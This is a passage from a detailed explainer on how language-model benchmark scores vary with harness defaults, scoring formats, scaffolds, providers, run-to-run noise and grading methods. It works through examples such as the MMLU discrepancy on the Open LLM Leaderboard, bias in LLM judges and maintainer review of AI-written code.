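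1. If people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, use that.
2. Otherwise, use the official implementation, if there is a clear one.
3. Otherwise, use the procedure on which people who evaluate models widely agree.
4. If there are several common procedures and no broad agreement, use the one that EleutherAI prefers, looking first at those in papers by model trainers.

Biderman and colleagues give four reasons for putting trainers ahead of the people who wrote the benchmark. In their experience, trainers are harder to persuade to change their habits than evaluators are. Many trainers don't release their models in the form they tested, so outsiders who want comparable numbers have to copy their procedure. Trainers also use new models first and tend to notice sooner which ways of testing them are productive. Finally, trainers have so much influence that a large share of users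 will follow them anyway.

Only the third reason is about the quality of the test, and the others are about making scores comparable. EleutherAI advises against comparing scores from different papers but expects people to do it anyway, and common procedures make those comparisons less misleading. Users can override any of the defaults, and the harness can save all outputs so that others can rescore them.

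The policy's weakness is that trainers have an interest in the result. Biderman and colleagues themselves describe the pressure on developers to choose prompts that make their models look good. Requiring wide agreement helps, because competitors have little reason to adopt a procedure that favours only one of them, but it protects less against a convention that raises everyone's scores.

Accuracy is the default metric for multiple-choice tasks, but it may be a poor choice for some uses. In experiments by Qian and colleagues on small models early in training, it came out ahead in only 6% of its comparisons. The probability of the correct answer, which can rise before the model gets any more questions right, came out ahead in 93%. On three larger models the gap shrank to 37% against 63%. Researchers who follow a small model through training therefore have good reason to change the default,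 while those who test a finished model have less. A steady metric isn't necessarily a relevant one, however, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up could meet all their criteria while measuring only a narrow skill.

The harness leaves users to decide what to evaluate and how to interpret the scores. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records. The harness can run a medical exam, a reading test and a translation test in the same way on ten candidates. The hospital must still work out whether those are the right tests, how much weight to give the exam relative to the reading test, and whether a model that scores 85% on both will leave an allergy out of a summary. Prescribing a fixed set of benchmarks would settle which tests to use, but a hospital and a game studio would get the same set despite their different needs.

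### Models that can't show their probabilities

lm-eval can connect to many commercial models through an API, a service that takes in text and sends back text. But its interfaces to OpenAI's chat models and Anthropic's models support only generation requests, because they don't provide the probabilities that the other two kinds of request need. A user therefore can't run the standard log-likelihood version of MMLU on Claude.

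To compare Claude with an open model on the same questions, the user has to have both models generate their answers. Comparing Claude's generative score with an open model's published log-likelihood score would mix a difference between models with a difference between tests. For tasks that use the harness's ready-made prompt formats, the user can switch to generated answers by adding a short suffix to the task's name. The score then depends on a filter finding the chosen letter in the text, and EleutherAI recommends reading the output for about ten questions before a full run.

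Running a large suite through an API is also expensive. Biderman and colleagues point out that the cost falls hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. Researchers who can't afford it have to rely on the developer's own figures.

### Tasks with tools and many steps

lm-eval has no request type in which a model calls a tool, receives the result and carries on. It prepares its requests before the model answers any of them, and each request returns one text or one probability. But some of the most valuable work models now do takes many steps, and what the model should see at each step depends on what it did before. To repair a bug, for example, a model may read several files, change some code, run the tests, study the error messages and try again.

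This is good enough for HumanEval, where the model writes a short program in a single response. The scorer can run the program, or the user can save the outputs and test them elsewhere if running unknown code on the same machine seems too risky. A developer could also connect a complete agent to the harness as if it were an ordinary model, since the harness only needs text back. But the harness would then score the final answer without any record of the steps that led to it.

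The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, another open-source evaluation framework, has features that EleutherAI's harness lacks. It supports multi-turn conversations and gives models tools such as a command line, web search and computer control. Evaluators can use its built-in agents, combine several agents, or run external ones such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

A model with a command line can do damage, so Inspect can run the model's code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limiting which tools the model has, preventing it from reaching the computer that hosts the test, and controlling its access to the internet and other networks. A test of hacking skills needs all three, but a test of arithmetic with a calculator needs little isolation.

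Such a test scores the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. A better search tool or a higher limit on the number of steps may raise the score without any change to the model. Someone comparing two models in Inspect should therefore give both the same scaffold. A company deciding between Claude Code and Codex CLI would do better to test each product with the scaffold it ships with.

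## Why does one benchmark give different scores when different people run it?

In 2023, people who followed Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, its top model at the time, scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Meta had adapted the Berkeley team's original MMLU code, while the leaderboard used lm-eval. To find out why the scores differed, Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and Stanford's HELM.

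### Three versions of MMLU

The three programs used the same questions and worked examples but scored the answers differently. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM took the model's most probable next token and gave a point only if it was the correct letter. The lm-eval code of January 2023 compared the log-likelihoods of four complete answers, each a letter followed by its text. The table gives the results for five of the models.

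| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of these scores is about 0.4 points. Chance can't explain a 15-point gap. The lm-eval version lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of most of the weakest, so adding a constant would not convert one set of scores into the other. It also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B. As Hugging Face pointed out, a team that had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it with lm-eval would have thought its training had gone badly wrong.

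The prompts also differed slightly. For instance, lm-eval left out a line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. This probably mattered much less than the scoring rule. The Berkeley and HELM prompts also differed slightly in wording, yet their scores were never more than 2.4 points apart. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, later tested eleven models with lm-eval and found that removing the subject line, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly changed their ranking.

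Volunteers soon rewrote the MMLU task in lm-eval to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began to rerun every model on its leaderboard.

### Letters or whole answers

Matching the original code made the scores comparable, but it didn't show that comparing letters was the better method. For example, Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the options. In MMLU's lettered format it got 26.5%, about what guessing would give. When they read the model's outputs, they found that it wasn't following the lettered format at all.

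They also ran five models on the harder ARC-Challenge questions in both formats, without worked examples.

| Model | Cloze format | Lettered format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by 7 points in the cloze format and by 30 in the lettered one. Biderman and colleagues suspect that the developers of several of these models used the lettered format for their published ARC scores without documenting it, which confused people who tried to reproduce the scores.

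The choice of format can also mislead researchers about why a model scores poorly. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, its own collection of text. Biderman and colleagues argue that if the lettered format had become standard a few years earlier, researchers could easily have concluded that the Pile was poor training data and spent months fixing the wrong problem.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that models moved by up to eight places in the MMLU rankings when the answer letters were replaced with rare symbols, the correct answer was always in the same position, or the questions were switched to the cloze format. Llama-2-7B normally scored 41.8%, but it scored 66.4% when the correct answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. Much of its score therefore depended on a preference for certain letters or positions.

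### Five stages where a score can change

A 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks shows how many other details can matter. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a score as the result of five steps, each applied to the output of the one before. For a model m, they write

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

A benchmark run starts with a dataset (D), turns its items into prompts (P), runs the model on the prompts (I), extracts and marks the answers (E), and combines the marks into one number (A). One study checked every step of eight benchmarks, with ten models and 48,662 questions. It found 15 "failure modes", some of them drastic. A failure mode is a feature of the procedure that can change a score when the model's ability stays the same.

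| Benchmark and model | One set-up | Score | Another set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Output ends at the first line break | 0% | Model finishes its output | 85.9% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Limit of 5 tokens | 0.3% | Limit of 16 tokens | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Output must match the answer exactly | 0.3% | Output must begin with the answer | 80.0% |
| CTI-Bench (one task), Gemma-4 | Unreadable answers don't count | 100.0% | Unreadable answers count as wrong | 0.2% |

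Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers. The official code for RedSage-Bench stopped the output at the first line break, which came in the middle of the reasoning, so there was no answer to mark. GPT-5.4 ran on Microsoft's Azure service, which doesn't accept an output limit below 16 tokens, so it returned an error message for every question. The marking code searched those messages for answer letters and found a few correct ones by accident, which produced the 0.3%.

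Gemma-4 scored 100% because the CTI-Bench code could parse only 2 of its 1,000 outputs, both of them correct, and excluded the other 998 from the calculation. When Berriche and colleagues used another language model to find the answers in the outputs, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

These are the worst cases, and anyone who read a few outputs would have caught most of the errors. For the models affected by a problem, changing the extraction rule had a median effect of only 1.3 points. Still, subtler extraction errors can produce believable results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to put their answer on a separate line, but its scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took an option from the explanation instead. This penalised wordy models and gave the paper's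 own fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test. The researchers wrote up the result before they found the mistake and withdrew the claim.

The difference between log-likelihood and generative scoring is harder to call an error. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% under log-likelihood scoring and 45.7% under generative scoring, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, so the choice of method reverses their ranking. The stop sequence didn't cause these gaps, because the generative runs didn't use it. Qwen3.6 likely scored lower under log-likelihood scoring because that method doesn't let it reason before answering. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. Most models were much less sensitive to the choice, with a median gap of 2.8 points.

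They then ran all ten models through their own harness, which kept the questions and correct answers but standardised the rest of the procedure as far as possible. Nine of the ten moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 questions from MMLU, the four models their developers had specialised for cybersecurity fell three to seven places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47. Resampling the questions rarely reversed a shift of three places or more. However, they didn't run the models repeatedly, so they can't say how much the rankings would change by chance from one run to the next.

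### Why prompts matter less than they did

The wording of an exam question probably matters less for current models than it did for GPT-NeoX-20B. Evaluators run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, in different ways even though it is simple to run. According to Epoch AI, lm-eval's prompt ends by telling the model to think step by step, while one of OpenAI's two programs asks for the answer on the last line in a set format. They also use different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

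In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that much of what looked like sensitivity to the prompt came from the scoring. They gave Google's Gemma-2 the ARC-Challenge questions in twelve wordings. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote its answers and another model judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Across four open models, the same change in scoring raised the average rank correlation between wordings from 0.30 to 0.92.

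On MATH, Hua and colleagues got rankings as stable as a model judge's by using ordinary software that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Wording still has some effect. Human raters checked answers from all six benchmarks in the experiment, and for 27% of the questions the answer was right under some wordings and wrong under others. These changes largely cancel out in an average, but a user who asks a question once may still get a wrong answer because of how it was worded.

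Developers have moved from exams to tasks in which a model works as an agent, and these depend on much more software. Part of that software is the scaffold, which determines the model's prompts and tools. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. Because the scaffold determines the tools, changing it can make a large difference to what an agent is able to do, even where the equivalent change to an exam would be a small difference in wording.

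Not everyone finds such large effects. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment called HarnessTax, which paired seven models with three scaffolds and found that the scaffold changed the cost far more than the success rate. The best pairing solved 97.8% of its attempts on one set of tasks, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. Epoch AI reports that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. In one of the paper's own cost comparisons, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 through a scaffold called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mainly because the provider could reuse more of the text that pi sent.

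### The company that runs the model

Several companies may offer the same open model, and Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in such models' scores. It ran GPQA-Diamond through many providers and kept everything else constant. Some rejected requests when they were busy. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the provider, so all three levels gave the same performance. Recently released models had more of these problems than established ones.

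For this experiment, Epoch AI marked a question wrong if it still returned an error after three retries. It doesn't normally do this in its published benchmark results, and the gaps would shrink for an evaluator who noticed the errors and repeated the failed questions. That takes time, and evaluators are under the most pressure to publish when a model is new. The format of the requests can also change the score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, tested its model on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, and reported a 23-point difference between using its own interface and using the common one modelled on OpenAI's.

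An agent's score can also depend on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under different resource limits. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits up to three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but didn't clearly change the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, Claude began to solve tasks that it couldn't solve before.

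One of the tasks requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data science software, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A generous limit lets both approaches work, so the limit affects which models do well. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the set-ups are documented and match.

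### Running the same test twice

Some variation remains even when nothing in the set-up changes. Epoch AI's scores of 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond illustrate this. For a model that scores 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 points. The 95% interval is 5.9 points either way, from about 71% to 83%.

This error has two sources. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and a different set of 198 questions might be easier or harder for it. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and p the average of these chances. The variance of the score then splits into two parts:

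p(1−p)/n = (average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ))/n + (variance of pᵢ)/n

The first part comes from rerunning the model and the second from drawing new questions. If the model always solves 64% of the questions, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the remaining 26%, its average is 77%. Rerunning contributes a standard error of 1.8 points and the choice of questions contributes 2.4, for a total of 3.0 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Averaging over ten runs reduces the rerun part to 0.6 points, but the total only falls to about 2.4, because all ten runs use the same 198 questions.

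To compare two prompts on these questions, an evaluator should look mainly at the rerun part. In the example, two single runs would often differ by 3 or 4 points even if the prompts were equally good. Epoch AI saw variation of about that size when it repeated a single set-up. To judge how good the model is at science questions in general, an evaluator needs both parts. A single run can't show how large each part is.

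Rerunning a benchmark can change the score even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups its requests, can change which token is most probable. In a long task, one different token may lead the model to open another file or try another repair. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

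Similarly, *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests models on web development, reports that two equivalent runs at temperature 0 gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks.

The noise is worse for a team that tests agents on only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The results of a typical pairing varied more between runs than the average results varied between pairings. Comparing two pairings by three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out much of this noise, but a company that tries two coding agents on one project for an afternoon learns very little about which is better.

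### What shared tools and records can fix

The MMLU case gives reasons to use public harnesses as well as to be careful with them. Hugging Face could find the cause because all three programs were open, and volunteers could then correct lm-eval for everyone. Outsiders can't do this when developers use private methods. Mai and Liang give the example of Google's Gemini Ultra in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. Google used a special prompting method to get the model's 90.0% on MMLU, but compared it with a GPT-4 score from the usual five worked examples. Under the usual method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% reported for GPT-4.

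Mai and Liang ran 25 models through HELM and compared the results with the developers' own figures. For 18 models, the two scores were within two points of each other. For the other seven, the developer's figure was higher, by up to 5.0 points. Developers may know which prompts suit their models, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But a buyer who compares figures from different developers is partly comparing how much care each put into its prompts.

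Published code is more useful than a description of the method, because the two don't always agree. The CyberMetric paper, which describes one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released program in effect uses 0. For one model this made a 40-point difference. Berriche and colleagues looked up nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks and couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone.

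Shared records of how each test was run also help. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common file format for evaluation results and a public database that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the settings, and what the metric means. Software automatically converts results from lm-eval, HELM and Inspect to this format. The database can hold both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores and show how the methods behind them differed.

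The format can also store the model's answer to every question, so researchers can find errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's published records, item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs contained different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, the published answers from a model called Pythia were all empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced text and a few correct answers.

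However, a common format can't supply information that nobody recorded. In 98% of the database's rows, the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. Given Epoch AI's results, the service is one of the most important things to know about an open model's score. The format's benefit will depend on whether laboratories and leaderboards start to fill in these fields.

Benchmarks change as people correct them, so recorded scores need version numbers. Terminal-Bench introduced a useful numbering system with version 4.0, which also set new time, processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method. When the first part of the version number changes, evaluators must rerun their models. When the second part changes, they only need to regrade the old outputs, and when the third part changes, the old scores still hold.

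### What a standard set-up can't settle

Running two models through the same harness with the same settings rules out many causes of a difference between their scores, but the settings may still suit one model better. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding models, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, with two scaffolds. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Devstral-2 scored 34.9%. With a simpler scaffold called nano-agent, they scored 31.4% and 63.5% respectively. DeepSWE-preview's developers had used R2E-Gym to train it, which may have helped it there. An evaluator could get reproducible results by standardising on either scaffold, but would reach a very different conclusion about Devstral-2 depending on which one they chose.

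Sometimes one format doesn't work for every model. Mai and Liang wanted to use identical prompts throughout, but Anthropic's service rejected their format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they told it to answer with a single letter. They changed the prompts for these models. Using the original prompts would have been more uniform, but the scores would have been a poor measure of what Claude knew.

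Evaluators can instead give each model the set-up that suits it best. This gives a better idea of what a model can do, but the result also depends on how much effort went into tuning, and developers usually put more into their own models. As with Claude Code and Codex CLI, the better choice depends on whether the evaluator is comparing models or finished products. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI reports a separate result for each combination of model and agent.

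Evaluators can also run several reasonable set-ups and report all the results, which lm-eval supports for prompts. If the same model leads every time, as Mixtral-8x7B does in both ARC formats, the choice of format doesn't affect the ranking. If the leader depends on the set-up, as it does with Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench, readers need to know which set-up is closer to the intended use.

People also disagree about what should count as a correct answer. Two of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit test whether a model can name the group behind an attack. Suppose the answer key lists "APT28" and a model answers "Fancy Bear", another name for the same hackers. A strict rule gives no point and a lenient one does. Some lenient rules also give credit for naming a related group. Berriche and colleagues found that the choice between such rules could change a model's score by up to 70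 points. A harness can apply the same rule to every model, but someone still has to decide which answers deserve a point.

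## How can a free-form answer be graded?

Free-form answers are hard to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A grader may need to know, for example, that "Fancy Bear" and "APT28" are the same hackers. The best automatic tools for recognising that two texts mean the same thing are language models, which are the systems being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Evaluators can restrict the answers so that simple software can check them, use software or another model to estimate whether an answer is right, or pay people to read the answers.

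### Narrowing the answer

Multiple-choice scoring avoids the problem by leaving only a few possible answers. An evaluator can also ask for a single number or name and compare it with an answer key. Some software enforces the required format by blocking every token that would break it, so a model that has to give a date can write only a date.

Multiple choice works well for questions that have a short answer anyway, but badly when the task is to compose the answer. Doctors have to reach a diagnosis without a list of options. A model that picks the right drug from a list might not have named it without the list, or might have left out the warning that goes with it.

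### Counting shared words

For longer texts, the oldest automatic method is to compare the model's answer with a reference answer written by a person and count the words and phrases the two share. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, both count n-grams, which are sequences of n words.

ROUGE-n is the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the answer. BLEU works in the other direction. Let pₙ be the share of the answer's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Then

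BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for answers that are too short. It equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, for a reference of r words and an answer of c words.

Suppose that the reference is "The patient should stop taking the tablets at once."

| Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must discontinue the medication immediately. | 11% | 0% | 0 |
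| The patient should not stop taking the tablets at once. | 100% | 88% | 0.66 |

The first answer is a correct paraphrase, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference. The second answer could harm the patient, yet it scores far higher because adding "not" breaks up only a few n-grams.

The example makes BLEU look a little worse than it is, because BLEU is meant to score a whole collection of translations, where such accidents partly average out. Biderman and colleagues also say these measures are inexpensive and, in theory, fully reproducible, although papers often omit the settings. The measures can help a team compare two versions of one translation system, but they are a poor way to decide whether a particular piece of advice is right.

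### Using a model as the grader

Evaluators can use a language model to grade free-form answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The model can recognise that "discontinue the medication" means "stop taking the tablets". The evaluator gives it the question, the answer and instructions, often with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and asks for a verdict or a score. Alternatively, the evaluator shows it two answers and asks it to pick the better one.

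Grading a free-form answer works best when the grader has a reference answer. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, had people check 300 answers against reference answers, and its model grader gave the same verdict on 92.67% of them. Without a reference, the grader may need as much knowledge of the subject as the model it is grading.

Raw agreement can flatter a grader, because two graders who nearly always say "correct" will agree often by chance. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa:

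κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of the answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared model graders with the combined labels of five experts on three questions about proposed laws, and found κ between 0.77 and 0.84. This is within the range for pairs of experts, which was 0.62 to 0.91.

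Results in medicine are more mixed. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 the same rubrics that physicians had used to score written answers. The table shows how often physicians agreed with one another and how often the best of the three models agreed with them.

| Task | Physicians | Best model |
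|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Write-ups of teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column makes model graders look better than they would be in practice, because nobody knows which model is best for a task until physicians have scored some answers. On the cases with the 19-point rubric, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude was the strictest of the three on the journal puzzles but gave higher scores than the physicians on the emergency cases.

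Model graders may be more reliable for finding the best system than for ranking the others. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they generally picked the same winner as clinical specialists but ordered the rest differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining several models didn't help and gave a correlation of −0.067.

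Some claims that models grade as well as people also rest on an uneven comparison. Studies often pool several people's ratings into one label, which smooths out individual quirks and makes the label easier to match than any one person's opinion. A fair test also measures how well a person left out of the pool matches the pooled label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) applied this test to three software benchmarks, and the best model graders from the original studies scored below the human baseline.

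*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) makes a fairer comparison and gets the opposite result. When judging which of two research reports was better, its model grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. But the study used only ten pairs of reports, and the confidence interval for the model's figure, 54% to 80%, includes the experts' 58%.

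### Do models favour their own answers?

A model may rank its own answers first because they are the best, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures bias by comparing the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the rank outside graders give that answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it. Models also overranked answers from related models by about as much, so using a relative of the tested model as the grader doesn't solve the problem.

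Buckley and colleagues looked for the same bias on four of their five tasks and found no systematic sign of it. They used different tasks and a different measure, so it is hard to say why the results conflict.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as bias. A model that gets a question wrong will often miss the mistake when it grades the answer, just as it would miss the same mistake by another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often a model prefers its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model. A grader that overlooks every model's mistakes equally adds noise, but it doesn't push its own developer's model up the ranking. Until researchers settle the question, evaluators can guard against self-preference by never letting a model grade itself or related models.

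### The scale changes the score

Evaluators who ask for a number also have to choose a scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the answers, the criteria and the grader fixed and changed only the scale, then converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded the answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average score was

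- 97.4 on a scale from 0 to 5
- 93.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and also from 0 to 100
- 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7
- 98.0 on a scale from −5 to 2.

Few people would choose the last two scales, but evaluators regularly use the first two, and the 4.1-point gap between their results is larger than many gaps between competing models.

Scores for individual answers changed more than the averages did. Across the twelve alternative scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale. The effect was stronger on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing, than on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Scales with an awkward maximum gave the strangest results. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, over 80% of scores changed by more than 10 points. One likely reason is that the grader tends to give round numbers, and a 7 on that scale converts to only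 80 out of 100.

Readers should therefore not treat 90 out of 100 from a model grader as a mark with a fixed meaning.

### Running the answer

When the answer is a program, software can grade it by what it does, regardless of how it is written. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs tests on code that a model has repaired. Two programs with no line in common both pass if both behave correctly. Software can likewise check whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, even if they are written differently.

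Tests will pass a faulty program if nobody wrote a test for the fault, and they can also fail a good program. OpenAI points out that the tests in software projects are often too strict for use in a benchmark, because their authors wrote them to check one specific change. For example, a test may require a particular error message that isn't in the task description.

A program can also pass every test and still not be ready to use. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared tests with human review in two studies. In the first, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them lacked proper documentation.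 Passing the tests still indicated useful progress, because the staff estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for the whole task.

For the second study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told which changes came from an AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

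After this correction, the approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the fault. METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes using the test results and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions.

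These figures don't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. A human developer would normally get comments and revise the change, while the models had one attempt. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a test

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to close this gap without asking a maintainer to read every submission. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Ordinary tests check whether the program works. Other software checks whether the model changed only the necessary files, and runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model adapts tests that are too rigid and grades qualities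 such as readability.

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on. A submission that misses a blocker scores zero. The other criteria add weighted points. In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, but the maintainer had made using the function for every line a blocker, because the lines would go to different places if someone later changed where the function sends its output.

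To find weak criteria, each task's writer tries to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether it fails.

The second version has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the user mentions only one, the model should fix both. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch in October with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These percentages are average scores, so they don't give the share of submissions that a maintainer would accept. When Cognition launched the first version, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks. Keeping the tasks private keeps them out of training data, but it also means outsiders can't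 check the criteria.

### Rubrics written by doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade medical advice. Unlike code, advice can't be tested by running it. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation between a user and a chatbot, and a model grader decides whether an answer meets each one. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes an error or a danger. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total.

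Suppose a user's father has sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for saying what to do while waiting and 5 for plain language, and deducts 6 for a wrong dose of aspirin. An answer that tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance but gets the dose wrong scores (10 + 5 − 6)/20, or 45%.

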